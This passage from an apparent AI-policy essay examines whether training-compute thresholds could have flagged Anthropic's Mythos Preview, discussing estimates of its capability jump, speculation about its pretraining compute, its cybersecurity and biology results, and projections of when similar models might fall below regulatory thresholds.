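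Anthropic reports that its models' general capability, measured on its own version of the ECI, rose at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the researchers divided the trend. The estimate is uncertain because few tests were hard enough for the new model. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but withholds the details as sensitive. The research could have concerned architecture, training methods or ways of using more compute.

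Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these security skills, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, a forecaster could not have predicted the jump from a list of the skills the developer was training for.

Some outsiders suspect that scale is the cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* speculates that Anthropic greatly increased pretraining compute, to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fits the trend given its greater size, and that the break in the trend is the renewed ability to build larger models. A comment on the forum version of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as reporting that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend. That would fit the size explanation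 if Opus 4.7 is smaller, but Anthropic has not published the size of either model.

There is better evidence that later training mattered too. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Both are versions of the same model, so they probably have the same size and architecture. The AI Security Institute initially reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which modeled an industrial control network. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed.

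If the guess of 10²⁷ FLOP is right, Mythos Preview used 100 times the EU's compute threshold and ten times California's. A compute filter would therefore have flagged it for testing, as Heim and Koessler intend. But the filter would also have flagged dozens of other models, and no one could have told from the compute figure that this one would be so good at exploiting software.

Compute also does not predict which dangerous capability will improve most. The training that produced the large improvement in cybersecurity also made Mythos Preview more capable in biology, but Anthropic judged its overall biological risk to be similar to that of its previous models. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about six times that much compute but did not appear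 to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. Other models with biological abilities were exempt from the threshold because biological sequences made up less than half of their training data.

The filter will become less reliable as the same skills take less compute to train. If Mythos Preview did take 10²⁷ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model with its abilities could fall below the EU threshold around the end of 2028. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, this would happen in mid-2030. Both dates assume that cybersecurity skills follow the general rate and that no new architecture changes that rate.
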